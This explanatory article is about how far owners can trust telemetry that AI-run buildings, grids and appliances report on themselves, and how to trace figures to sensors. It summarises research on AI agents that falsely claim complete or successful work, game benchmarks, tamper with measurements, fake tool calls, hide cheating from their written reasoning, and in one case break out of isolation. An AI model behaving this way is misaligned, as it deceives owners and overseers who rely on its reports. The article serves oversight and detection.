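# Trusting self-reported telemetry from AI-controlled physical systems

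## Controllers that report on their own performance

Telemetry is the measurements and status reports that a machine sends to the people or other machines overseeing it. In an office building, it includes room temperatures, fan speeds and electricity use. On a power grid, it includes the output of a battery or solar inverter, and in a home, the hours a heat pump ran. Most telemetry passes through the controller, the hardware or software that reads the sensors and sets the equipment. So the controller usually also supplies the figures people use to judge how well the equipment ran.

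Self-reporting is mostly harmless in a simple thermostat. The thermostat can be wrong, but nothing in it favors errors that make its performance look better than it is. An optimizing controller can drift toward such errors because it searches, by planning or by learning, for the actions that score best on a stated measure, and these errors can raise the score just as a comfortable room does.

### One classroom, one loop

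Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues (2026), in *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control*, take as their running example a teaching building in Burnaby, Canada, with four storeys, about 20,000 square metres of floor and ten air-handling units. One of those units sends air to six classrooms and an office on the top floor. Reduced to a single classroom on a winter morning, the control loop works like this:

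1. A sensor on the wall turns the air temperature into an electrical signal.
2. The controller subtracts that reading from the setpoint, the temperature someone has asked for. A typical heating setpoint in the review is 69.8 °F (21 °C) from 7 am to 10 pm, and 60 °F overnight.
3. From the difference the controller works out a command. The usual method, called PID, combines the present error, its running total and its rate of change.
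4. An actuator carries out the command. Here it is the motor on a valve that lets hot water into a heating coil.
5. The air warms, the sensor sends a new reading, and the cycle repeats.

The building management system, the software that connects all the control loops, copies the readings into a data store, and a dashboard draws its charts from that data.

If the sensor reads one degree high, the controller will hold the room at 20 °C, the store will log 21 °C, and the dashboard will show the room on target all winter. The loop can't detect the error because every part of it depends on the same reading. The system has no record of the ground truth, meaning the actual air temperature.

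Many reported figures are a step further removed, because software calculates them and no instrument measures them. The Burnaby system collects data from "virtual meters" as well as from sensors. The heat that a coil delivers, for instance, follows from the airflow and two temperatures:

$$\dot{Q} = \dot{m}\, c_p\, (T_{\text{supply}} - T_{\text{mixed}})$$

Here $\dot{m}$ is the mass of air passing per second, $c_p$ is the heat needed to warm a kilogram of it by one degree, and the bracket is the temperature rise across the coil. If air enters at 15 °C and leaves at 20 °C, but the supply sensor reads one degree high, the calculated rise is six degrees instead of five and the reported heat is 20% too large. In one field installation that Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describe, the software estimated the heat going into individual rooms from the power of the whole unit and the size of each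 inlet pipe, rather than measuring it.

An optimizing controller normally sits above this loop and leaves the valves to it. The controller in *Generalizing HVAC Control With Domain Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is typical. At each step it reads the zone temperature, power consumption, electricity price, occupancy and a weather forecast, then makes a small change to the thermostat setpoint. Its score rewards low electricity cost and steady comfort, so temperature and power affect both its decisions and its score. In a real building, the owner's dashboard would show them too.

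Commercial products combine the two roles more openly. According to Climate Control News' *Adding AI layer to BMS* (2026), R-Zero sells a platform that connects to existing building management systems, finds inefficiencies, ranks the fixes and measures their results. This is convenient, but it means the party that proposes an improvement also evaluates it. *Toward Self-Adaptive Physical AI* (Kaushik, Tan and Yu, 2026) uses the same arrangement in a team of language-model agents running a simulated wheat farm. Some agents choose the irrigation and fertilizer, and another evaluates the outcome and sends its assessment back to them. The components that read the crop and soil data are fixed programs with no language model, so they cannot hallucinate measurements, and many products could adopt this precaution.

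### Four causes of a misreport

A misreport is any report that differs from the ground truth. There are four quite different ways to get one.

- Something breaks. A sensor drifts, a wire comes loose, or a data feed freezes on an old value. ASHB's *AI HVAC Optimization in Smart Buildings*, an industry guide, counts broken sensors among the red flags that an owner should deal with before adding AI at all.
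- An owner or vendor cheats. Someone who profits from the figure edits the records, or ships software that misbehaves on purpose, as Volkswagen did with its diesel cars.
- An outsider attacks. The classic form is spoofing, which means feeding a sensor or data channel a false signal that looks real. Language models add another route, because they read manuals, work orders and operators' notes, and an attacker can plant instructions in that text.
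- A controller learns it. During training or operation, some behaviour raises the measured score without improving the outcome, and the learning process keeps that behaviour because it scored well.

Cheating and attacks require a person with a purpose, but a broken sensor or a learned controller can produce false reports without any intent to deceive. People often talk about learned controllers as if they had such an intent. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a text on training controllers by trial and error, describes a learned policy as optimizing "the reward actually implemented, not the intent imagined by the designer". It is harder to say whether a language-model agent that writes a false status report intends anything, but an owner can decide to buy a separate meter without settling that question.

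The distinction still matters in practice because the causes produce different patterns of error. A broken sensor is about as likely to read high as low, while fraud and learned score-raising both tend to make performance look better than it is. However, not every flattering error is a sign of cheating. When a fault makes a building look bad, someone complains and an engineer fixes it, but a fault that makes it look good can remain for years. Over time, the accidental faults that remain will also tend to be flattering.

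The causes also differ in how they respond to checking. A stuck sensor stays stuck whether or not anyone inspects it, but a dishonest vendor or an attacker can study the inspection and work around it. A controller that is still learning is in between. If the result of the check feeds into its score, training will also push it toward getting around the check.

### Why a score puts pressure on the measurement

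A little notation helps here. Call the controller's action $a$, the real outcome $U(a)$ and the measurement error that goes with that action $E(a)$. The controller is scored on the measured result:

$$M(a) = U(a) + E(a)$$

If the error is the same whatever the controller does, it doesn't affect the choice of action. A power meter that always reads 5 kW low misleads the owner but doesn't change which action the optimizer ranks best. When the error $E$ depends on the action $a$, however, raising $E$ counts for as much as raising the outcome $U$. If $E is easier to raise than $U$, the search will tend to favor actions that increase the error. A more capable optimizer tries more actions, so it is more likely to find these. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* uses a formal definition from Skalse and colleagues, which calls a reward hackable when optimizing it can lower the true reward. By that definition,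 most practical rewards are hackable to some degree.

The same text gives the example of a robot that learns to trigger a sensor without doing its task. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) models a subtler case. A simulated running robot earns reward for forward speed, which a real machine might measure with a downward-facing optical sensor. Such sensors overestimate speed when they get too close to the ground, so the researchers added a bonus to the reward whenever the robot ran fast with its front end very low. They judged the robot on its reward without the bonus. In another task, one region of space stood in for a button that tampers with the reward. A standard learning algorithm consistently discovered the exploit once a training goal happened to fall inside that region. The experiments were all simulated, and the researchers planted the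 weaknesses themselves. The results are good evidence of how learning algorithms respond to a loophole, but little evidence of how many loopholes a real air-handling unit contains.

In the running-robot case, the sensor worked as sensors of that type do and the log recorded its output accurately, but the number was wrong because the robot's own posture had put the sensor where it misreads. This is gaming the sensor's surroundings. In a building, it would mean warming the air around the thermostat and leaving the rest of the room cold. Altering the data is different because the sensor produces a correct value and something changes it afterwards, in the controller, on the network, in the data store or on the dashboard. Comparing the stored record with the raw signal can expose altered data, but detecting a gamed sensor requires measuring the room some other way.

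The research vocabulary doesn't follow this distinction exactly. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) uses "measurement tampering" for interference with sensors or data collection, and "reward tampering" for changes to the score itself. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) describes an AI system manipulating several measurements at once to create the illusion of good results. If a system can do this, agreement among its own readings is weak evidence that they are accurate. However, that work used text datasets and language models, not physical equipment.

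Whether a controller could alter its records or exploit a badly placed sensor depends mostly on what it has permission to change. The heating controller described earlier can only make small adjustments to a setpoint within a safe comfort range. It can't alter records because it has no access to the data store, but it could in principle come to favour setpoints at which a badly placed sensor makes its performance look better than it is. This is less likely if engineers train it in simulation and then freeze it, because it never learns the quirks of a particular building. A language-model agent with write access to the building's database could do both.

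### What AI runs today

The term "AI control" often covers three arrangements. In advisory control, the software recommends and a person decides and acts. In supervised control, the software issues commands within limits while people watch or approve them. In autonomous control, the software makes routine decisions without people.

*Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (Neubauer, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives the most careful count of what language models do in buildings. It covers 66 peer-reviewed studies on heating, ventilation and air conditioning, and rates none as ready for industry to adopt now, three as near-term and 63 as research-only. Four studies reached a pilot in a real building, and none reported sustained operation. Of the 15 studies on control, 12 ran only in simulation. One of those 12, on a hospital chiller plant, is labelled a field study,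 but its methods section describes a simulation calibrated to the plant. The strongest real trial lasted about seven and a half weeks in an office, with people in the loop.

Neubauer and colleagues also examined who had authority over the equipment. In four studies the language model issued commands without prior human approval, all in low-stakes comfort or advisory settings. No study let a model control safety-critical equipment unsupervised. Neubauer and colleagues want hard limits outside the model, a fallback controller and independent sensor watchdogs in place before anyone does so, and they found none of these in current prototypes. The missing watchdogs are the most relevant gap here, because without them the owner and the model rely on the same sensors for information about the building.

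The review lags behind the field because it stops at papers indexed by the end of March 2026 and leaves out preprints and vendors' demonstrations. It also covers only language models. Conventional machine learning, predictive control and reinforcement learning are more widely used for fast control, though they too have far more simulation results than field trials.

Honeywell Technologies launched a building platform called Forge Cognition in October 2026, after a trial on about 900 pieces of equipment at Nvidia's headquarters. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Honeywell Technologies launches a 'brain behind the building' with Nvidia and Dell* that the platform has manual, semi-autonomous and autonomous modes, and that the company has not switched on the autonomous mode. Its chief technology officer, Suresh Venkatarayalu, expects people to stay in the loop for perhaps two to three more years.

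Advice from these systems also needs checking. The platform's headline energy saving, close to 10%, is one the companies have identified but not yet achieved. Honeywell also says the platform cuts unnecessary building alerts by up to 90%, which means the software filters what operators see. Operators can open each alarm the system has classified and mark whether they agree, which is a real safeguard as long as someone keeps doing it.

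Grid operators have so far used AI mostly to advise. The California grid operator uses AI agents in production to review planned outages. Khuhro, in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, reports that the agents process more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes each night, and that human reviewers make the final decisions. Khuhro is an executive at the firm that built the system, so the performance figures come from an interested party. In Texas, ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) likewise describes machine learning as giving operators real-time insights and recommendations. *Market Insight*, a report by the consultancy Verdantix, finds that adoption is accelerating in forecasting and planning but is still limited in real-time autonomous control.

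Autonomous appliances are harder to count. ASHB recommends learning thermostats to owners on small budgets, and *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025) lists devices such as smart meters among the ways AI enters the electric grid. Neither gives a count of how many such devices make their own decisions. A thermostat that learns a household's habits and adjusts the heating without anyone's approval is autonomous in the ordinary sense, though the stakes are low, and in most homes nobody checks its readings.

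### Who relies on the figures

A building owner uses a controller's reports on its own performance to decide whether to keep paying for the software. If the reports are wrong, the owner pays for savings that never happened and may wear out equipment that the dashboard shows as healthy. Tenants and householders lose comfort or money, often without finding out. A regulator who accepts a false figure certifies a building or product that breaks the rules, which puts honest competitors at a disadvantage.

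Grid operators have the least time to discover an error. They balance supply and demand minute by minute, so if a thousand batteries report power that they did not deliver, the grid is immediately short of power. Unintentional faults can also spread. Khuhro relays a warning from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory that stale data can lead AI agents to invalid answers and potentially to cascading failures. Operators may also be unable to reconstruct events afterwards. An expert interviewed in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) said that most utilities could not work out what an AI system had read, what it did and why.

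Some utilities have more power than others to fix this. Stewart and colleagues found no widespread regulation of AI in the electric sector and expect standards to lag behind adoption. Large utilities can try competing tools on their own test beds, but small ones tend to buy a finished product and often lack the bargaining power to make the supplier change it.

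## How often AI systems misreport their own work

AI systems can learn to misreport, which is a newer problem than faulty sensors, cheating vendors and outside attackers, which all predate AI. Most measurements of learned misreporting come from language-model agents doing office and software work. An agent here is a language model that calls tools, such as a file reader or a database, in a loop until it decides the job is finished. It then usually writes a final message about what it did, and this message is a self-report, much like a controller's dashboard.

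The chance that a job ends in a false report of success is a product of two rates:

$$P(\text{false report}) = P(\text{failure}) \times P(\text{reports success} \mid \text{failure})$$

Headline figures often give only the share of failures that a system hides, which can be alarming on its own. A system that hides 80% of its failures but fails in one of every hundred jobs sends a false report on 0.8% of jobs.

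### Agents that claim to have read every file

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, September 2026) introduced OverclaimBench. An agent overclaims when it reports work that its own record shows it did not do, such as reading a file it never opened. The definition doesn't depend on the agent's intent or the quality of the finished work.

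Each test gives an agent a folder of files and asks for a review. There are five scenarios:

- planning a software team's next round of work from its backlog
- vetting a collection of mathematical proofs
- auditing the security of a billing service
- reviewing the configuration of a company's infrastructure
- deciding whether a payments service is ready to ship

The files always fit within the amount of text the model could take in at once, and the researchers broke no tools and withheld no inputs. The prompt also asked the agent to explain how it had scoped its review, so an agent that had read half the files could say so.

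Eight of the twelve models were commercial and ran in their vendors' own software: Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5, three versions of GPT-5.6, Grok-4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The other four, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.8-27B, GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.3-Flash, have downloadable weights. Each model attempted each scenario 20 times, except that Gemini refused the three code reviews, for a total of 1,140 runs.

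To measure coverage, the researchers recorded everything the agents' tools returned. They listed the lines in each file that appeared nowhere else in the folder, and counted the file as touched if at least one of those lines reached the agent. This standard is lenient, since reading only the top of a long file is enough. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, then compared each final report with the list of untouched files and judged whether the agent had disclosed that it missed files, not mentioned it, or claimed a complete review.

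Agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs (67.9%). They claimed a complete review in 409 of these runs and didn't disclose the gap in another 213, so 80.4% of the reports on incomplete runs were misleading. The misleading share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for one version of GPT-5.6. Of the 988 reports that mentioned no gap, 63% were misleading.

Agents that left gaps in their reviews missed more of the one to four defects the researchers had planted in each scenario. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had touched every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed 76.8%, but their readers knew to look again. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had seen all the evidence for it, and 1.8% of the time otherwise.

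Requiring agents to split the work among helper agents raised coverage, but 83% to 100% of the reviews that remained incomplete were still misleading, depending on the model. More capable models in the same family were no more honest about gaps. OpenAI had earlier trained a model to admit failure on impossible tasks, but its later GPT-5.6 models were misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete runs.

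The 67.9% figure is not a base rate for agents in general. Smyth and colleagues made the folders large and scattered the evidence, partly because simpler folders didn't reliably produce the behaviour, and they tuned the scenarios mainly against Claude Opus. The 80.4% figure also varied considerably between scenarios, but it is somewhat more robust. The rate was above 50% for every model, and agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it.

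### Claims of success checked against the database

An airline's AI agent tells a customer that a $686 refund has gone through, but the database has no record of it. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, June 2026) calls this false success, and compares agents' claims with the final state of the systems they were working on.

Most of the data come from tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations. After each conversation, a program checks whether the database matches the state the task required. Of 9,876 conversations, 1,730 failed, and in 36% of those failures the agent claimed success in its closing message. Advani labeled the messages automatically by their wording, then checked 200 by hand and agreed with the automatic label on 91.5% of them.

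In the study's AppWorld tests, where agents carried out tasks in simulated email, payment, music and shopping apps, agents reported success in 75.8% of the failed runs that had a status. The agent wrote "success" or "fail" in a status field, and automated tests checked what had changed in the apps, so no one had to interpret any wording. The 75.8% figure is not the chance that a report of success is false.

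It also covers only two of the four agent designs. Advani left out the other two because they wrote "success" whenever they finished, even if they had failed. Building owners should watch for the same problem, since a status light that can only turn green is no evidence that a system is working. The models in this part, including GPT-4o, were old by the end of 2026.

The false-success share of failures varied so widely between models that an average is a poor guide to the particular product an owner is buying. On AppWorld it ranged from 67% for LLaMA-3 to 89% for DeepSeekCoder. On tau2-bench it ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Qwen3-Max-Thinking's written reasoning tended to contain arguments that an action should have worked rather than checks of whether it had.

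False success also varied by setting. It made up 45% of failures in the airline conversations and 48% in retail, but only 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer could check the state of the system independently. Advani treats the effect of independent checking as a hypothesis, because only one setting allowed it and that setting may differ in other ways. The result still gives tentative support for buying a separate meter.

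Asking another language model to check the record worked badly. Advani scored each checker by how often it would rank a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a genuine one, so guessing scores 0.5. None of the five models scored above 0.65, even when given the full task specification, because they treated confident closing language as evidence that the work was done. A simple statistical classifier based on word patterns scored 0.83. When each method could flag 10% of conversations for human review, the classifier caught 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best language model. Half of the classifier's flags were false alarms, and it lost much of its accuracy when moved from airline to retail conversations, so it would need retraining for building logs.

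### A robot's belief and the state of the room

Of these experiments, the closest to physical control is a simulation. *From Language to Action* (Shaji, Huppertz and colleagues, 2026) has a language model drive a one-armed wheeled robot around a two-room home. The model has to put a mug, a box and a cube on a shelf, then swap the mug and the cube, which requires temporarily setting one of them down elsewhere. At the end, it reports whether it believes the task succeeded. The researchers compared that belief with the objects' positions in the simulator.

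All the models put the objects away in at least 80% of trials. Swapping was harder. Claude 4 Sonnet succeeded in all 16 of its trials, DeepSeek V3.1 in 75.5% of 306, Qwen3 Coder in 66.2% of 320, and GPT-4.1 in 44.4% of 81. Qwen3 Coder and GPT-4.1 sometimes reported success after failing, and DeepSeek did so after every failure, about 75 times. Some models also refused to start a task because they treated it as already done.

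The misreports seem to come simply from missing feedback. Each tool reported whether a single movement had worked, but nothing checked the whole room, so the model had to keep track of the objects itself. The system then stored the model's own verdict in a memory used in later attempts. Shaji and colleagues suspect that wrongly labelled memories explain why Qwen3 Coder got slightly worse at swapping as its memory grew. A building controller that learns from its own logs could go wrong in the same way.

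The robot's task was unusually easy in some respects. The simulator gave it exact object positions, with no camera or sensor noise, and an object stuck to the arm whenever the arm came close enough. However, the models date from 2025, and the researchers used heavily compressed versions of DeepSeek and Qwen. Compression can make a model worse.

Setting the three studies side by side shows how much the failure rate matters. The last column is the product of the other two.

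| Study and task | Failed or incomplete | Of those, misleading | Misleading, as a share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues: file reviews | 67.9% | 80.4% | 54.6% |
| Advani: customer service | 17.5% | 35.6% | 6.2% |
| Shaji and colleagues: DeepSeek swapping objects | 24.5% | 100% | 24.5% |

### Error or intent

An AI system can misreport its work because it has lost track of it, and the direction of its errors can help show whether this has happened. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) had agents on tau2-bench include in each message to the customer a label for how far along the task was, then compared the labels with the state of the environment. GPT-5.5 was usually right before it acted and after it finished, but in the middle of a task it was right about one time in ten or less. Most of the wrong mid-task labels named a stage the agent had already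 passed, so they understated its progress.

GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, named the right stage at every mid-task checkpoint, once the researchers allowed for a formatting quirk. When tasks were complete, it was right only 48% of the time, and every error understated its progress. Pressure to look good wouldn't produce these errors. Other errors did overstate progress. In one run, a simulated phone connection measured 27.5 megabits per second against a target of at least 200, and the agent declared the job done.

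Other evidence points to behavior that is closer to intentional. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) asked seven agents to build statistical prediction models and get the best score on a public test. Each task contained a shortcut that raised the public score but was useless on a hidden set of fresh data. In one task, the same users or devices appeared in both the training data and the public test, so an agent could look up part of the answer instead of predicting it. The judges, again language models, classed 57.1% of runs as cheating.

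Six of the seven agents showed signs of recognizing the problem, such as naming the shortcut or questioning their own method, in at least 88% of the runs where both judges agreed that the agent had cheated. An explicit rule against shortcuts lowered the cheating rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%. Newer models may well do better. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

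Even awareness of a shortcut doesn't amount to a plan to deceive the owner. Smyth and colleagues offer two explanations of overclaiming that need no such plan, though they tested neither. Training may reward a convincing summary because the grader, whether a person or a program, can't see what was done. Or the training tasks may have been so easy that the model always finished the work and said so, in which case it could have learned only to say so.

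### Measurement tampering

All of these agents left the measuring equipment alone. A system that tampers with its own measurements would be more worrying.

The classic example comes from OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which describes a method, developed with DeepMind, for training simulated robots on human judgments. A person watches two short clips and picks the better one, and the software infers a score from those choices. One robot that was supposed to grasp objects instead learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The camera worked, but the evaluators couldn't judge depth from a single viewpoint. The researchers fixed the measurement by adding thick white lines to the scene as depth cues. An owner can usually change how a system is measured too.

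*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) puts camera-angle tricks in the same class as interference with logs and software tests. Smyth and colleagues relay a case of agents interfering with their own records, which was investigated by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. Agents at OpenAI that were supposed to run in isolation broke into the infrastructure of the AI company Hugging Face while trying to game a test. They expected the scorer to inspect their transcripts, and at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls, meaning entries for actions that were not what they seemed. No physical equipment was involved, but this is the closest case in this evidence to a controller falsifying its telemetry.

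Researchers had started working on detecting such behaviour well before that. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, from 2023, addresses how to tell whether an outcome is real when every measurement looks good. The researchers assumed that people have some trusted cases, simple enough to be sure no tampering occurred, and many untrusted ones where they can't tell. A detector has to learn from both without being told whether the outcomes in the untrusted cases were real.

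One of the four datasets consists of short programs about a diamond in a vault. Three measurements check for something shiny, something hard and something labelled as a diamond, and in the difficult cases all three pass even though the diamond is gone. Four detection techniques beat the simple baselines on this dataset. On a dataset of stories about an AI system facing an audit of its profits, the best technique was far from perfect. On a dataset of computer programs that passed their tests but might be wrong, no technique closed much of the gap to a detector trained on the true answers.

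One of the more successful techniques was to train a detector on cases in which the measurements disagreed, on the theory that disagreement often means something like a failed attempt at tampering. A telemetry operator who deletes odd readings as noise would lose that evidence. However, the researchers constructed all the tampering themselves, so the results don't show how well the techniques would catch a system that had learned to tamper.

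In later work on a related problem, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* used a model's internal activity to flag unusual behaviour. The detectors worked well on some tasks but not all. When EleutherAI, a research group, tried the approach on a different model with the same training, performance on non-arithmetic tasks was much worse, and the group called the overall results discouraging. A building owner can't expect to rely on such a detector yet.

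### When a penalty falls on the written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and often openly mention a shortcut when they take one. Developers may be tempted to punish the model for these mentions. Google described a case in October 2026 where this happened by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), which explains the company's approach to its new model, reports that a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning in a small training run that was not part of any production model.

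Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while signs of cheating in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of cheating cases in which the model didn't mention the cheating rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the scoring process, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, which suggests that a penalty in the scoring process caused the decline.

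Anyone who judged that model by its written reasoning would have thought it was improving. The same could happen with a building agent if its vendor used customers' complaints about the log to train it. Reading the log does no harm, but a clean log is weak evidence of good behavior once the system has been trained to produce one.

### From software tasks to buildings and grids

None of these studies measured a controller running a real building, battery or appliance, so they don't show how often one would misreport its work. Volkswagen's diesel cars had a controller that misled inspectors, but people designed it to do so. How far the evidence from software applies to physical systems depends mainly on what kind of system produces the figures.

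OverclaimBench applies best to language-model agents that handle documents. An agent that reads a week of alarms, reviews maintenance records or closes work orders does much the same job as the agents in the benchmark, and its summary can likewise fail to mention what it skipped. The California grid operator's outage-review agents also work through a large batch of documents, and the human reviewers can correct for a skipped request only if they know about it. Fixed software that counts the requests each agent has opened would help.

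OverclaimBench has almost no bearing on an optimizer that only adjusts a thermostat's setpoint, because such a system writes no account of its work and its figures come from sensors through ordinary code. The robot hand with the badly placed camera is a better comparison. But a setpoint optimizer has far fewer actions to try than an agent operating a computer, and in a real building it can learn from only one winter a year.

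Another advantage of physical systems is that people can notice some failures without checking for them. People in a cold classroom will complain, while an error in a file goes unnoticed if nobody reads it. Complaints help expose false reports about comfort but rarely about energy, since no tenant can feel whether the building used 5% less electricity than it otherwise would have. A missing kilowatt from one home battery in a fleet of thousands is just as easy to overlook.

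False reports may also be harder to catch in a building. The researchers could check every claim against a transcript or database they controlled, but a building's owner often has only the vendor's log. Gipiškis and colleagues consider measurement tampering especially applicable to AI systems that affect the physical world, though this is a judgment about where the risk lies rather than a count of cases.

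An owner can still roughly estimate how many false reports a language-model agent will make. Suppose the agent carries out 200 equipment checks a month and fails to complete 5% of them, or ten. If it hides failures as often as the customer-service agents did, the owner will receive three or four false reports a month, or about eight at the OverclaimBench rate. Both the 5% and the choice of rate are guesses, but the owner can replace them with figures from their own system by repeating a random sample of the checks by hand.

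## Tracing a reported figure back to its sensor

Repeating a check by hand helps only if the person doing it knows what the reported figure stands for. A dashboard may show a room at 21 °C because a sensor measured the air there, because software estimated the temperature from the room next door, or because someone set the target to 21 °C. All three look the same on the screen. Tracing a figure means working back from the display to a physical sensor, one step at a time, and noting each step where the controller or its vendor could change the number.

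### What to write down

Large commercial buildings can have tens of thousands of sensors, according to the National Research Council's *Challenges in Federal Facility Control System Cyber Security* (2023), so nobody will trace every figure. It makes sense to start with the ones that decide a payment, a compliance report or an alarm. Each needs eight entries:

1. Physical quantity. Give the unit, place and period: "electricity used by chiller 2 since midnight", not "cooling energy".
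2. Sensor. Find the actual instrument, and note where it sits and the lowest and highest values it can read.
3. Calibration. Note when someone last compared the instrument with a trusted reference, and how.
4. Conversion. Write down the formula that turns the signal into the reported unit, with every constant in it.
5. Averaging. A 15-minute average can hide a five-minute failure.
6. Gap-filling. When a reading fails to arrive, software may repeat the last one, draw a line between its neighbors, or count it as zero.
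7. Storage. Note who can edit the database, and whether the original reading survives a correction. A tamper-evident log, in which later edits show, is better than a promise.
8. Display. Check the rounding, and whether the screen shows the time of the reading or only the current time.

The next step is to mark the write points, meaning every link that the controller or its vendor can alter. These include settings, because someone who changes a calibration offset or an efficiency constant changes the reported figure as surely as someone who edits the database, and usually leaves less trace. At a write point the owner has only the vendor's word, though this isn't evidence that anything is wrong. Outsiders may also have access. According to the National Research Council's white paper, security standards for building networks don't cover the sensors and actuators themselves, and how to tell a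 hacked sensor from a faulty one is still an open question.

The trace should also give each number one of four labels:

- A measured value comes from an instrument that responds to the quantity itself.
- A calculated value combines measurements through a known formula, like the coil heat in the Burnaby classroom.
- An estimate needs a model or an assumption about something nobody measured.
- A command record shows what the controller told the equipment to do.

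A figure calculated from several others is no more reliable than the least reliable of them. If software multiplies two measured temperatures by the pump speed the controller requested, the result partly reflects a command rather than a measurement, no matter how many decimal places it has.

### Three Mile Island: a lamp that showed the command

Equipment usually does what it is commanded to do, so command records usually match its actual state, and people come to read them as measurements. Operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania did this on March 28, 1979.

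At about 4 am the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened as designed to let steam and water out. It should have closed 13 seconds into the accident, but it stuck open. A lamp on the control panel showed that the electric power that opened the valve had gone off, and the operators took this to mean that the valve was shut. It stayed open for two hours and 22 minutes.

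The President's Commission on the accident found that the plant had added the indicator light because the same valve had stuck open a year earlier. Monitoring the valve was the right choice, but the light showed only that a signal to close it had been sent.

The temperature of the drain pipe leading from the valve was better evidence. One emergency procedure gave a pipe temperature of 200 °F as the sign of an open valve, and the recorded temperature reached 285 °F. But this valve or another one had been leaking slightly for some time, so the pipe normally ran hot and a high reading no longer stood out. The shift supervisor remembered readings of just over 200 °F before the accident, and he attributed the new ones to heat left over from the valve's brief opening.

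At 4:11 an alarm signaled high water in the sump of the containment building, a clear sign of a leak. It was one of more than 100 alarms in the early stages, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The printer that logged the alarms ran more than two hours behind.

The operators also drew the wrong conclusion from an accurate measurement. Water was boiling inside the reactor, and the steam was pushing water into the pressurizer, a tank that keeps the cooling system under pressure. The operators saw the level in the tank rising and, as they had been trained to do, took it as a sign that the system had plenty of water. They cut the emergency cooling from about 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100, which left much of the reactor core uncovered and severely damaged it. A trace that starts with the physical quantity is meant to catch this kind of substitution, in which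 a measurement of the tank was used to infer the state of the core.

Building logs can mislead in the same way as the lamp when they list a "valve position" or "damper position" for equipment that has no position sensor. An owner can ask the vendor which wire carries the position reading back. If there isn't one, the entry records only the position that was commanded.

### Texas City: a reading that was wrong but plausible

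On March 23, 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, restarted a 170-foot distillation tower after a month of maintenance. They pumped liquid in for more than three hours without letting any out. The liquid overflowed, escaped through a vent stack and formed a vapor cloud that exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. The US Chemical Safety Board described the explosion as the country's worst industrial accident since 1990.

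All that morning, the control room display showed a nearly normal level that was slowly falling. The Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) compares it with the true level, which investigators worked out afterwards:

| Time | Display | Level this implied | True level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:16 am | 93% | 8.65 ft | 67 ft |
| 11:50 am | 88% | 8.4 ft | 98 ft |
| 12:42 pm | 80% | 8 ft | 140 ft |
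| 1:04 pm | 78% | 7.9 ft | 158 ft |

The instrument could sense liquid only within a five-foot span near the bottom of the tower, so no reading from it could have indicated a level of 158 feet. Its calibration was also wrong, because the setting didn't match the density of the liquid in the tower. The Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP* reports that the setting came from data sheets that had probably not been updated since 1975. The density error may also explain why the reading fell, since the furnace was heating the liquid and hot liquid is less dense.

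The steady fall made the reading convincing. The operator at the control board expected the level to drop as the tower warmed up, because in his experience it did. If the number had frozen or jumped wildly, he might have sent someone to look.

Several other pieces of evidence could have corrected him:

- A separate high-level switch should have set off an alarm during the night, but worn parts had jammed it. The operator took its silence as confirmation that the level was fine. The crew didn't know the level at which it was supposed to sound, so they had no way to notice that it hadn't.
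- The alarm that shared the faulty instrument did sound, at 3:09 am, and stayed on throughout. Crews routinely filled the tower past that point, and had exceeded it 65 times in the last 19 start-ups, so it meant nothing to them.
- A sight glass, which is a window for seeing the level directly, had been too dirty to use for several years.
- The flow readings showed 20,000 barrels a day going in and 4,100 coming out. Even the 4,100 was false, since the outlet valve was shut. But taken at face value, the two readings meant that the tower was gaining about 28,000 gallons an hour, and it holds 154,800. They appeared on separate screens, and neither the software nor the written procedure called for comparing them.

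BP operators had reported that the level instrument was inaccurate, but supervisors put off the repair until after the start-up because time was short. A supervisor also told technicians to stop checking the alarms, then initialed the procedure as though the checks were complete. A signature in the calibration column of a trace therefore doesn't prove that anyone did the calibration.

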